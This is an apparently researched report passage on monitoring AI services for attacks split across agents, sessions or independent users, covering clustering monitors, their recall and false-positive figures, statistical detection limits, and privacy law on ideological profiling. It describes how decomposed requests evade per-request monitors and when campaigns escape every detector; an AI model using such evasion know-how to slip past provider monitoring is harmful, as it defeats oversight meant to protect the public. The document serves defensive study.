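No request comes near 0.8, so a monitor that judged them one at a time would never trigger a review. The fifth request brings the cluster's total to 1.90, and the second model then reads the entries from A, B, D and E together. The request from C, perhaps a student's, is no longer on the list because four others look more suspicious.

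The second model may find that the four requests are steps in one break-in, or that they come from four people taking the same computer security course. The requests could get exactly the same scores in either case. The researchers told the model not to deny a request merely because people mention vulnerabilities or hacking contests, and to treat similar evidence from several sessions as much stronger than repetition within one.

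### Results

Brown's team hid attacks based on 50 tasks in simulated data-centre traffic. In each attack, one AI model acted as supervisor, dividing the task, giving the parts to other agents and combining their answers. A weak model that solved none of ten hard tasks by itself solved more than a third of them when it could delegate parts to a stronger model. A standard monitor, which scores one agent's context at a time, caught the divided attacks about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of agent attack.

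The researchers compared their monitor with that standard monitor on recall (the share of attack campaigns caught) and false-positive rate (the share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged). With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor had a recall of 81.1% to 87.2% at false-positive rates of 2.35% to 3.09%, depending on its settings. The standard monitor had a recall of 75.0% at a false-positive rate of 2.72%.

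With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, both monitors did worse. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the new monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns, compared with 55% for the standard monitor, but it still missed about a third. That rate also produces about 147 false flags for every 100 harmful conversations. Would-be attackers are presumably much rarer than one in a hundred on a real service, which would make that ratio worse.

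The new monitor also scored better on delay. At a more sensitive setting with the same hundred-to-one traffic, it caught 85.0% of campaigns with a delay score of 25.4 harmful steps. This was about 30% lower than the score of the standard monitor, which was 37.2 with 68.3% of campaigns caught. The delay score treats a missed campaign as if the monitor had let it run to the end, so some of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns rather than catching the same ones sooner. At this setting, the new monitor wrongly flagged 4.30% of harmless conversations, while the standard monitor had to flag 9.01% to catch the same share of campaigns.

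The monitor added negligible delay for about 99% of traffic because it sent only a small share of requests to the second model.

Brown's team does not claim to have solved the problem. The monitor works when the parts of an attack leave enough related evidence to form a cluster, and when the provider can filter out enough harmless traffic that harmful conversations are not too rare. Its advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

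### Why the parts resembled one another

Each attack in the test had one supervisor and one objective, which left traces in the requests. In one published example, a puzzle from a hacking contest, several agents worked on the same short script. One printed its contents, another searched it for text in a certain format, and a third worked out the values of its variables. Their instructions differed but named the same file and concerned the same kind of work. An embedding model would probably place such requests near one another.

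Independent cells have no supervisor to give them all the same file. Their requests might still form a cluster, depending on what the cells have in common, and there are plausible arguments for and against this.

Accounts used by independent cells might look more alike than accounts that divide one attack between them. Independent cells cannot pool their work, so each has to do the whole project. If the project involves ten questions, ten cells may produce ten versions of each question, whereas an organised team needs to ask each one only once. Cells that have read the same press reports or the same manual may also use the same terms.

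But this kind of likeness may be of little use. An embedding model that sorts by subject would put the ten questions about a car dealer's opening hours in one cluster and the ten requests for help with an angry statement in another. From the first cluster, the second model would receive only ordinary questions, and the monitor might discard most of the entries as duplicates. To detect the plan, the monitor would have to link the same ten accounts across clusters, but each account's history would already contain the plan.

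The monitor also has difficulty with requests that show no sign of misuse, because it works by adding up weak signs. A hacking task produces technical requests that a first model can rate as somewhat suspicious. But a person who plans to burn vehicles may need only a few facts that anybody might want. If each of those requests scores zero, adding the scores together won't reveal the plan.

Comparing accounts helps most when each cell leaves some suspicious evidence but not enough to act on, perhaps because it does most of its work offline or with another company's model. Even then, the evidence is weaker than it would be if one operator ran all the accounts. If one person controls accounts A, B, D and E in the example above, the provider has four pieces of evidence about him, but if the accounts belong to four strangers, it has only one piece about each. The cluster might show that a new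 manual is circulating, which would be useful to know and would make each request somewhat more worrying, but it would not show that any particular one of the four intends to use the manual.

### Searching for a shared purpose

Cells might also look less alike than the parts of a divided attack, because they choose different targets, live in different places and write in their own words. Ordinary embeddings would then place their requests far apart. Researchers have tried to overcome this by training embedding models to place texts with the same purpose close together, even if their subjects differ.

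*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheme to sell fake concert tickets. Someone planning it might ask about ticket security features, home printing, photographs for online listings and resale websites. An ordinary embedding model treats these as four separate subjects. The researchers trained a small model on pairs of questions from the same project so that it would learn to place such questions close together. They tested it on reworded questions from projects it had not seen. Its ten closest matches to a question included 64.9% of the other questions from the same project, compared with 58.8% for the best ordinary model, which was more than 25 times larger.

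The trained model also worked well with unrelated traffic. When the researchers mixed the questions into 50,000 real user requests, its closest match came from the right project 95.7% of the time. This fell to 77.2% when they added five similar questions that served other purposes for each original question. In the hardest version of the test, the five models they compared found a correct first match for only 51% to 62% of questions from harmful projects, against 88% to 96% for harmless ones.

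That result matters for independent cells because journalists, students and customers would ask similar questions for other purposes. A large service might offset the problem by collecting more evidence about each user, but the test couldn't show this because it gave the models only the text of separate questions.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does not use account information. The researchers trained an embedding model to cluster the parts of a harmful goal tightly together and to push harmless requests away from them. If a new request lands close enough to an earlier one, the monitor treats it as part of an attack. A second, ordinary embedding model first checks whether the request nearly repeats an earlier one, and if so, the monitor gives it the same verdict. This prevents the monitor from blocking a harmless question just because many people ask it.

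TwinGate stopped at least one part of more than 76% of the harmful goals in the test, and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one version of the test, it first caught something at about the third request on average. A comparison system that relied on ordinary similarity did far worse, even with a larger embedding model.

TwinGate ignores accounts, so its verdict is the same whether ten requests come from one operator or from ten people. This is the best reason to expect its results to carry over to some extent to independent cells. The goals in its data also tend to be general, such as burning down a house for the insurance money, so two strangers planning the same kind of crime would count as having the same goal.

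However, AI models produced the test requests by splitting up a written goal, and the researchers included that goal in training so that TwinGate would learn to link its parts. Real cells begin with a manifesto, a grievance or a news report, and nobody has written down a single goal from which all their questions follow. The researchers found that TwinGate still worked when a model not used in training did the splitting, which is encouraging, but that model was also deliberately splitting a single goal.

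Cells may also act months apart, so a monitor must store requests for a long time. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory could search 6 million stored requests quickly but slowed sharply at 7 million, and Tamkin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that people were already sending AI models millions of messages a day. By merging similar requests, TwinGate kept most of its performance when it could store only a quarter of the traffic, even though the researchers spaced the parts of each attack as far apart as they could.

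### What newer experiments have tried

Several experiments since May 2026 test parts of this question, all with a single attacker. The closest is *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), which used real chatbot conversations and added 50 accounts belonging to one attacker who wanted to copy the model. No individual account was unusually active. The detectors looked for groups of accounts whose topics had shifted in the same direction.

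When all 50 accounts drew their questions from one collection of mathematics problems, the three main detectors caught the campaign in 86% to 100% of the weeks Khilar had set aside for the final test. When the accounts instead sent a random selection of real users' requests, the detectors caught nothing. One detector also raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks when a few harmless accounts worked through the same mathematics test. It had detected a shared change of subject, which need not involve any harm. Khilar argues that such benign coordination among ordinary users limits every monitor of this type.

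Independent cells could produce a shared change of subject if they talked about their cause a lot. But Khilar's attacker controlled at least 14% of the monitored accounts, each of which sent about 33 requests per week, all for the campaign. A few cells on a large service would make up a tiny fraction of its accounts, and most of their requests would be unrelated to their cause.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, gave a version of the monitor by Brown's team a harder test, in which innocent users asked for the same pieces of code as the attacker. Under strict limits on wrongly blocked requests, the monitor stopped none of the attacks.

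Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose a system that keeps a running list of the components of a known attack that each user has obtained and raises a flag once the list is complete enough. They assume that the attacker keeps to one user ID. If a provider merged the lists of ten strangers, the merged list could be complete even though no one has all the components, because the strangers never exchange what they have obtained.

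None of these experiments involves separate people who pursue the same goal without contact. The simulated Telegram channels that picked up a campaign's message on their own came closest, but they were AI agents repeating an opinion on a public network. Whether clustering would find independent cells among an AI provider's users therefore remains untested.

A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, in which novices worked separately on the same biology tasks, could provide a first test. Researchers could mix records of the participants' AI use with ordinary traffic, then check whether a monitor groups the participants together and how many ordinary biology students it groups with them. The participants would be imperfect substitutes for cells, because they all received the same tasks from the same organiser, whereas real cells choose their own targets. A monitor that failed to group these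 participants would be unlikely to do better with real cells.

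## When do ordinary users hide a campaign from every monitor?

By comparing accounts, an AI provider might learn that a campaign exists among its users without learning who belongs to it. Statisticians have studied both detecting a campaign and identifying its members, and detection usually takes much weaker evidence. Both become harder when ordinary users behave alike for innocent reasons.

### Adding up weak scores

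Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, asked how to tell whether a small fraction of a large set of measurements is unusual when no single measurement stands out. They took the name of their method, higher criticism, from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story in his 1976 class notes at Princeton about a young psychologist who runs 250 statistical tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce about 12.5.

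Tukey turned the colleague's point into a formula. For n tests and a significance level α,

HC = √n × (share of tests significant at α − α) / √(α × (1 − α)).

The formula measures how many standard deviations the number of significant results is above or below the number expected by chance. The psychologist's score is −0.43, whereas a score of 2 or more would suggest that some of the 250 results were real. Donoho and Jin extended this by calculating the score at every significance level up to a chosen maximum and keeping the highest value. The test can then find an excess at the level where it is clearest, even if nobody knows in advance how many measurements are unusual or how unusual they are.

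One use they suggested was early warning of a biological attack, when a few places report slightly more illness than normal. A provider could similarly score each account for signs of a harmful plan and then check whether too many accounts have high scores.

### About 251 cell members in a million accounts

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and 251 of them belong to members of independent cells. Ordinary accounts' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The members' scores follow the same curve, shifted upwards. How large must the shift be before the provider can tell the members are there?

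In the theory, the number of members among N accounts is N^(1−β), so a higher β means that members are rarer. Since 251 is about 1,000,000^0.4, β is 0.6. The theory writes the shift as √(2r × ln N), where r measures the strength of the signal. For β between 0.5 and 0.75, Donoho and Jin show that higher criticism can detect the members' presence once r exceeds β − 0.5, which is 0.1 here. The shift is then

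√(2 × 0.1 × ln 1,000,000) ≈ 1.7 standard deviations.

Below this boundary, every possible test fails as the population grows. Identifying the members takes a much stronger signal than detecting the campaign. Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, explain that an analyst can identify most of them only if r exceeds β. When β is 0.6, that requires a shift of about 4.1. Identifying every member without a mistake requires a shift of about 8.6.

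The gap exists because many ordinary accounts score fairly high. About 48,000 of them score above 1.7, the average for a member. If an investigator examined every account above that score, only about one in 385 would belong to a member.

Higher criticism can do better when it is applied to higher scores, at about twice the shift. Few members score that high, but the number of ordinary accounts falls even faster as scores rise. However, 1.7 is a theoretical limit for ever larger populations, and a million accounts are too few to reach it. At that shift, about 12 members and 450 ordinary accounts would score above 3.3. The number of ordinary accounts varies by about 21 through chance alone, so the extra 12 would not be noticeable. Donoho and Jin warn that the number of measurements needed near the boundary can become enormous. Their simulation used an easier case, with 1,000 unusual measurements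 in a million and a shift of 2.04.

With a shift of 3, the members' presence would be obvious. About 13 ordinary accounts would score above 4.2 by chance, along with about 29 members. Finding 42 accounts where the provider expected 13 would be very strong evidence that not all the accounts are ordinary. But the other 222 members would score below 4.2, where ordinary accounts far outnumber them. For such cases, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) recommends the more modest goal of testing whether any signals exist, without trying to identify them all.

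Pooling scores in this way adds little to checking each account separately when there are very few members. According to the 2004 theory, higher criticism has a lower detection boundary than a search for the single highest score only if the members outnumber the fourth root of the population, which is about 32 for a million accounts. If only ten of those accounts were members, the provider would need a shift of about 3.1 to detect their presence by either method, and about 4.8 to identify most of them.

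### Real users are not independent

These calculations assume that accounts' scores are independent of one another and that the provider knows exactly how ordinary scores are distributed. Real users share teachers, employers and news, so their scores rise and fall together.

Hall and Jin (2008), in *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence*, found that weak, short-range connections between measurements have little effect on higher criticism. With strong connections, the test behaves as if the data consisted of very large blocks and it could use only one measurement from each. If a million accounts fell into blocks of a thousand, for example, the test would have about as much information as it would from a thousand independent accounts.

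A small change in ordinary behaviour can also cause a false alarm. Suppose 5% of accounts normally score above some level. In a million accounts that is 50,000, and the number typically varies by about 218 by chance. If a television documentary about arson prompts more people to ask about it, the share might rise to 5.1%. That adds 1,000 accounts, more than four times the chance variation, so the test raises an alarm. The 251 cell members, with a shift of 1.7, would have added only about 115.

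The scores really would have changed, but the alarm would not show whether a campaign or a documentary had caused the change. Statisticians can adjust for correlations between measurements if they know them, and the 2015 review describes a version of higher criticism that uses them to improve detection. But a provider can rarely know in advance which users will react to the same programme.

### Google Flu Trends

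Google had this kind of trouble with a much more common subject, flu. In 2008 it launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated US flu levels from people's searches. The system compared the 50 million most common searches with official figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness, and kept the 45 that matched best. It needed only the number of searches, not which searchers were ill.

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, checked Google's flu estimates against ten years of medical records. The estimates accounted for 91% of the weekly variation in national flu figures during the period Google had used to build the model, but 64% on new data. For New York, the share fell from 89% to 3%.

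The original Google Flu Trends model almost entirely missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, estimating only about 3% of the excess illness that doctors reported nationally. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) describes an updated model, introduced in September 2009 and based partly on data from the start of the pandemic. The updated model later overestimated flu. In the 2012–13 season, it estimated that flu-like illness peaked at 10.6% of doctor visits, when the real figure was 6.1%. Its estimate of excess illness over the whole season was 2.68 times too high, and it put the start of the season eight weeks too early.

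Olson and colleagues think that changes in how people searched may have contributed, along with differences between flu seasons in who fell ill and where. *Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks* (2024) criticises the original model for using the same searches every year while people's habits changed. Google may have influenced those habits. *Using Social Media to Predict the Future* (2017) notes that if a search engine suggests to someone with a cough that it might be flu, that person may then search for flu too.

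*Nowcasting economic and social data* (2014), which uses Flu Trends as its example, argues that search data can be accurate if people search independently, but become less reliable the more people influence one another. A healthy person who has just watched a worrying news report may type the same words as someone with a fever.

*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) describes a model that combines searches with recent official flu figures. It outperformed every earlier model based on Google searches. An AI provider couldn't correct its estimates in the same way, because nobody publishes a weekly count of active cells. Cells are also far rarer than flu, so a much smaller change in ordinary behaviour would hide them.

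### The most distinctive innocent group

Higher criticism scores each account separately and then pools the results. A monitor can also look for groups of similar accounts, much as the clustering monitor from Brown's team groups similar requests. Khilar studied the limits of this approach for detecting operators who copy an AI model through many accounts, but much of the theory applies to any group that a provider tries to find from the group's requests alone.

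Some group of users will look coordinated in almost any week. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's software may send nearly identical requests from several accounts. Without a threshold, a monitor that reports the most coordinated group will therefore always report one.

Khilar calls the necessary threshold the benign-coordination barrier. If the provider accepts a false alarm in 1% of innocent weeks, the barrier is the score that the most distinctive innocent group stays below in the other 99%. Suppose the barrier is 8. A campaign that scores 7 may be the most coordinated group on the service in most weeks, but the monitor won't report it, because innocent groups reach 7 in more than 1% of innocent weeks.

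The barrier depends only on ordinary users, so a provider can measure it without having seen a campaign. The provider has to use whole past weeks, because shuffling accounts from different weeks together would break up the innocent groups and set the threshold too low. It also has to keep measuring, because ordinary behaviour changes. In Khilar's data, thresholds based on early weeks caused false alarms in 12% of later innocent weeks instead of the intended 1%.

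### When innocent users look identical

Sometimes an innocent group looks exactly like the campaign in everything the monitor can measure. Khilar proves a limit for this case that applies to every possible test. The chance of detecting the campaign in a given week is at most the false-alarm rate divided by the chance that such an innocent group appears in an ordinary week.

Suppose that an innocent group of users whose activity looks identical to the campaign's appears in 20 of 100 weeks without a campaign. If the provider allows one false alarm in those 100 weeks, the test can flag the group in at most one of the 20 weeks, or 5%. The test cannot distinguish a week with the campaign from a week with the innocent group, so it also detects the campaign at most 5% of the time.

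If the innocent group is present every week, the limit falls to 1%. The test is then no more likely to raise an alarm in a week with a campaign than in a week without one. The provider could detect more campaigns by accepting more false alarms, but in this case the two rates would rise together.

The limit does not apply if the innocent group appears in 1% of weeks or fewer. The proof also assumes that the group appears independently of what other users do that week, and that the match is exact. Two groups that look alike to one monitor may differ in a way another could measure, such as how individual users' plans develop over time. Khilar concludes that a lasting defence needs a feature of this kind.

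### A small difference takes longer to detect

If a campaign differs slightly from every innocent group, the provider can detect it eventually by collecting evidence week after week. Khilar uses a standard result from the statistician Abraham Wald to estimate how long this takes:

average number of weeks ≈ ln(1 / false-alarm rate) / D.

D measures how different a week with the campaign looks from a week without it. If D is 0.5, a typical week of evidence multiplies the odds that there is a campaign by about 1.65. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the evidence has to multiply those odds by about 100. This takes about 9 weeks if D is 0.5 and about 92 weeks if D is 0.05.

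The formula gives the best possible performance under ideal conditions. It assumes that the campaign continues throughout, that the weeks are independent, and that the provider knows what weeks with and without a campaign look like. A practical version that Khilar tested needed about three weeks to report even an obvious campaign, because it limits how much evidence any one week can add.

A monitor could take years to detect a few cells. Khilar considers accounts that look just like ordinary accounts interested in a certain subject, so a monitor can detect only a rise in the number of such accounts. In the chat data, about 0.25% of accounts in a given week were mainly interested in mathematics, the subject of the study. If the same share of 100,000 accounts were interested in a violent cause, there would be 250 of them, and chance would move that number by about 16. By Khilar's formula, ten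 extra accounts would take about 23 weeks to detect. Among a million accounts, ten extra would take about 231 weeks, or more than four years.

Twenty cells would take a quarter as long to detect as ten, since the time falls with the square of their number. But the estimate assumes that ordinary interest varies only by chance, when a single news report could bring in thousands of people. Many plots would also end too soon to be detected. Jensen and colleagues found that most recent American plots ended within a year of the choice of target. A movement can last much longer than one plot, but different people may be active in it each month.

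### What Khilar's detectors caught

Khilar tested the theory on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar treated each scrambled internet address as one account, although several people can share an address. The development data contained about a million messages from 98,331 addresses between April 2023 and April 2024. Khilar tuned the detectors on these data, then ran them once, unchanged, on 17 later weeks so that they weren't tested on the data used to tune them.

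In those later weeks, the three main detectors caught most of the simplest campaigns, in which one operator's 50 accounts all used the same collection of mathematics problems. The detectors also raised false alarms in just under 2% of weeks without a campaign, about twice the intended rate.

Tests that scored each account separately caught the same campaign in at most 1% of the development weeks. Higher criticism, which pools those scores, did no better and raised false alarms in 7.5% of innocent weeks. The evidence was in the resemblance between accounts. Each campaign account looked fairly normal by itself, so the individual scores hardly shifted and higher criticism had little to add up.

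One of the main detectors also detected the campaign while missing most of its members. When it raised an alarm in the development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts it named belonged to the campaign, but it named only 12% to 31% of the campaign's 50 accounts, or roughly 6 to 15.

When a provider is looking for an operator, a partial list of accounts can be enough to start with. In another test, Khilar began with 30% of a campaign's accounts, as if the provider had already linked them by other means, and looked for the accounts most like them. This found 96% to 100% of the whole campaign, although the test assumed the provider knew how many accounts to look for. It worked because all the accounts drew on the same collection of problems.

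The results were much worse when the campaign made up a smaller share of the accounts. At 2.5% or less, Khilar found no usable detector, because every detector either missed too many campaigns or raised too many false alarms. A campaign of 50 accounts on a service with 100,000 would make up only 0.05%.

In one experiment, Khilar kept the campaign at 50 accounts and added increasing numbers of ordinary accounts, collected from different weeks. The table shows how often one detector found the campaign by itself, and how often the campaign would have passed the threshold if someone had given the detector a list of the accounts to examine.

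| Total accounts | Campaign's share | Detector found the campaign | Campaign passed the threshold once its accounts were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

Even among 10,000 accounts, the campaign was more distinctive than the innocent groups, but the detector no longer picked out the right accounts to examine. A second detector, which checked several candidate groups instead of one, found nearly all the simple campaigns at every size. But both results relied on thresholds set with knowledge of the test data, which a real provider would not have. With realistic thresholds, the second detector's false-alarm rate in large populations was at best 5%, not 1%. The experiment may also make the task look easier than it is, because mixing accounts from different weeks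 removes much of the coordination among ordinary users.

Coordination among ordinary accounts can change considerably. Khilar measured how closely these accounts moved together, compared with the same data after shuffling. Their coordination was 1.14 times the shuffled level in the development weeks and 2.22 times in the later weeks.

A campaign is also harder to detect the more closely it imitates ordinary users, but this imitation made campaigns less useful to the operator. Campaigns that escaped every detector improved the operator's own model at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did. That figure comes from one small model and one mathematics test, so it may not hold elsewhere.

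### Cells among people who ask the same things

Independent cells would not have this disadvantage, because they really are ordinary users. They also do not take their questions from one collection, as the accounts in Khilar's simplest campaigns did.

When the cells do ask about the cause, law-abiding sympathisers, critics, researchers and journalists are asking about it too. For a well-known movement, such users are probably present every week. If a monitor measured only interest in the cause and could not distinguish these users from the cells, its chance of detecting the cells would be no higher than its false-alarm rate.

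A real monitor would probably do somewhat better, because the match is unlikely to be exact. Sympathisers may ask about the movement's ideas, while a cell also asks about a particular building. But people ask about buildings for many reasons, so the difference may be small. By Wald's formula, a monitor would need many weeks to detect a small difference, and a cell that acts once may be active for only a few weeks.

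The problem gets worse after a widely reported attack, because the innocent groups stand out most just when other cells are most likely to be active. A threshold based on quieter weeks would produce false alarms, and one high enough to avoid them would probably miss the cells.

The provider might learn little even from a correct alarm. Movements like the Earth Liberation Front publish their aims and claim their attacks, so anyone who follows the news knows they exist. The provider lacks the names of the people who intend to act. An alarm could be more useful for a new cause that has not yet reached the news.

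A partial list of names would also be less useful against independent cells than against an operator. If a detector correctly named six cell members, the provider could investigate them, but they could not lead it to the rest. It could look for similar accounts, as Khilar did, but with a political cause, many of those accounts would belong to sympathisers and researchers.

The same is true of a more active test that Khilar proposes. The provider slows down a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checks whether their work moves to other accounts. In simulations, the test caught every operator who reassigned the work, but it also reacted to a harmless team with a shared workload in 82% to 98% of runs. It would find no connection between independent cells, because they share no work.

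The limits are less severe when a cell's own account contains strong evidence. In the idealised model, if ten members among a million accounts had scores about five standard deviations above average, the provider could pick out most of them individually, without showing that they had anything in common. A cell that used one account to plan a complete attack might leave that much evidence, but someone who asked only a few ordinary questions would not.

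## How many innocent people would be flagged, and may ideology count as evidence?

Even a detector that catches nearly every cell member would mostly flag innocent people, because members are so rare. When their share of the whole population, called the base rate, is very low, a tiny error rate among ordinary users produces far more flags than there are members.

Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, 200 of which belong to cells, and its detector catches 99% of those 200 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

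| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cell members | 200 | 198 |
| Everyone else | 99,999,800 | about 100,000 |

About one flag in 500 is right. Only one account in 500,000 belongs to a member, so a flagged account is about 1,000 times as likely to belong to one as an account picked at random. But for half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary account in 500,000. Catching the two members it missed would barely change the share of flags that are right.

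Both error rates in the example are optimistic. The monitor from Brown's team, for instance, wrongly flagged 1.47% of harmless conversations in one test and more in others.

A large provider could check 100,000 flags. At 20 minutes each, this would take about 20 people one year. But if a member has asked only ordinary questions, a reviewer couldn't tell them from an innocent user by reading the account.

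### When a second check helps

Suppose the provider runs a second check on the flagged accounts, which keeps the flag on 90% of the members and wrongly keeps it on 1% of the innocent users. That would leave about 178 members and 1,000 innocent users, so about 15% of the flags would be right. A third check of the same quality would leave about 160 members and 10 innocent users. The provider would then have missed about 40 of the 200 members, but about 94% of its flags would be right.

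This works only if the checks are independent, meaning that innocent users who set off the first are no more likely than other innocent users to set off the second. Suppose the first detector reacts to sympathy for the Earth Liberation Front and the second to interest in the movement's texts. Both measure the same beliefs, so a peaceful sympathiser or a student writing a thesis may set off both. If 80% of the innocent users flagged by the first check also set off the second, 80,000 of them remain alongside the 178 members, and only about one flag in 450 is correct.

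A human reviewer who sees the same messages as the detector and knows it flagged the user may repeat its mistake. A relative's warning or a seller's report of an unusual purchase would be better evidence, because its errors have different causes from the detector's. But police are more likely than an AI provider to have such evidence.

### The case against data mining

Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, used similar arithmetic in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) to argue against proposals to search Americans' records for signs of terrorism. They objected to predictive data mining, which searches large data sets for statistical patterns that might reveal unknown plotters, but not to following links from a known suspect.

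They argued, first, that terrorism offers no useful patterns. Banks can train fraud detectors on thousands of known cases a year, whereas major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years, and each is planned differently. Looking for anything unusual does not solve the problem, because everyone is unusual in some way.

Their second argument was that mistakes do more harm in counterterrorism than in marketing. When a shop uses data mining to decide who receives its advertisements, more than 90% of recipients typically do not respond, but each failure costs the shop only about a dollar. A mistaken suspicion of terrorism exposes an innocent person to investigation and takes an investigator away from real leads.

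Jonas and Harper described how Hank Asher, the owner of an information company, searched its records for possible terrorists in the days after September 11, 2001, using criteria that included ethnicity and religion. Of the 1,200 people he listed as the biggest threats, five were hijackers who had died in the attacks. More than 99% of the list was therefore wrong, even though Asher already knew who had attacked and how.

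The list was still far better than chance, since 1,200 people chosen at random from the US population would almost certainly have included none of the 19 hijackers. But Asher made it with hindsight, so it does not show what he could have found a week earlier.

Jonas and Harper preferred to start with known suspects and trace their links to other plotters. US agencies already knew about two of the 9/11 hijackers, who had used their real names on driving licences and bank accounts. Others in the group shared addresses, phone numbers and a credit card, so investigators who pursued the first two might have exposed more of the plot.

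This is good advice against an organisation like al-Qaeda, but independent cells have no such strings to pull.

The argument about missing patterns is weaker for AI providers than it was in 2006 for government records of purchases, travel and phone calls. A chat may contain a plan in plain words, which a language model can recognise without studying thousands of earlier attacks. The argument still holds for a cell that asks only ordinary questions.

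### The reply

Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, answered these arguments at a US Senate hearing, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). Taipale argued that the comparison with advertising was misleading. The important measure is "lift", or how much more likely a selected person is to be the right one than a person chosen at random. Any real lift helps investigators decide where to spend their time.

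Taipale also thought that analysts could find patterns in the more common activities that precede attacks, such as identity theft, acquiring weapons and watching a target. He criticised examples that apply one test to a whole population. A real system would start with a higher-risk group, apply a rough test, and then use a more accurate, resource-intensive test on the people who remained. It would also follow links from confirmed suspects to find accomplices whom the earlier tests had missed. He cited research in which such a design greatly reduced false positives and missed almost nobody.

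The successive tests could help with independent cells, as the arithmetic above shows. But the recovery step would not work for them, so the 40 members missed in the example would not be found. Taipale wrote that his design worked best where suspects had strong group links. Choosing the starting group is also a problem, since the easiest way to do so for a political cause is by ideology.

The two sides were closer than the debate suggested. As Taipale pointed out, Jonas had written earlier in 2006 that data mining could help set priorities among people the authorities already had a reason to look at, such as visitors with expired visas. Taipale wanted a match to lead only to further screening, never automatically to a serious penalty.

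They disagreed mainly about how well such systems work, and the public had little evidence on this. Stanford CIS (2006), a comment from the university's Center for Internet and Society, sided with Jonas and Harper and said that data mining invaded privacy with no matching gain in security. But Harper (2007) acknowledged in written answers to the Senate committee that secrecy made it hard to tell which programmes used data mining or whether it was effective. Similarly, outsiders have difficulty judging how well an AI provider's detection works if the provider does not publish its error rates.

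### What a shared ideology proves

Suppose all 200 cell members express support for their cause, and so do a million other users. About one in 5,000 supporters is then a member, compared with one in 500,000 users overall. Support for the cause is therefore evidence of membership, but a provider that acted on it alone would wrongly flag about 5,000 people for each member it found.

Reading about a cause is even weaker evidence. Garfinkel gave the example of a pamphlet against nonviolence, and noted that searches for "environmentalists and violence" and "McGovern for President and Earth First" would both find it. So even a person's search terms would not show what they meant to do with the document.

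An AI provider sees more than a list of downloads, because users often say what they want from a text. One user may want an extremist manual summarized for an essay, while another may ask how to apply its advice to a particular building. The second request is worrying because of what the user wants to do, regardless of the user's beliefs. Garfinkel's objection applies fully when users ask only what a text says.

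### Belief, interest, intent and preparation

A provider's evidence about a user may concern belief, interest in violence, stated intent or preparation. The table applies these four categories to the man who wants to burn vehicles at a car dealership. The last column is a judgement about what a provider could defend, not a rule that any provider has published.

| Evidence | Example | Who else might do this | Defensible response |
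|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | He says such cars are destroying the planet | Peaceful environmentalists | None |
| Interest in violence | He keeps returning to past arson attacks | Students, novelists, worried residents | A closer look at the account if the interest is persistent |
| Stated intent | He says he will burn a named dealership | People who are joking, venting or writing fiction | Human review, and a police referral if the threat is credible and imminent |
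| Preparation | He asks when that dealership is unguarded | Employees, security staff | Refusal of help that would serve an attack, and review together with the rest of the account |

Jonas and Harper describe a US Supreme Court case, *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), that suggests a test for preparation. An experienced police officer saw several men repeatedly walk past a shop window as if planning a robbery. The court ruled that he could question and search them briefly. In Jonas and Harper's reading, the men's behaviour fitted a pattern of robbery planning and no common pattern of innocent behaviour.

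An AI provider could apply the same two-part test before restricting or reporting a user. Asking about a dealer's opening hours fails the second part. Threatening the dealership and then asking about its guards would probably pass the test, unless the conversation was clearly fiction.

A provider can also ask whether it would act if the user held the opposite political views. If a threat to burn a dealership justifies a referral when an environmentalist makes it, it also does when an angry former employee makes it. This rule would also cover people like the Southport attacker, who had a history of violence but no clear ideology.

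Ideology could still help a reviewer interpret a threat, for instance by explaining why a user chose a particular target, but it should not be the reason for opening the review. Interest in violence is harder to judge, as the argument among OpenAI's staff over the Tumbler Ridge account showed.

### Political opinions under European law

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception applies. A provider that labeled an account "radical environmentalist" would very probably be processing such data.

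Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* summarises the exceptions, which include explicit consent, manifestly public data, and substantial public interest. Private chats are not public, and few users would explicitly consent to political profiling. A provider might try to rely on substantial public interest, but that exception requires a basis in EU or national law.

Every use of personal data also needs a general legal basis, and fighting crime may not be enough for a private company. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined the facial-recognition company Clearview AI more than €30 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that Clearview had cited the interest of police and other organisations in using its database, but the authority answered that fighting crime did not qualify as a "legitimate interest" of such third parties. An AI provider that monitors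 its own service to enforce its own rules has a better argument than Clearview had, but would be unwise to justify political profiling as a way to help the police.

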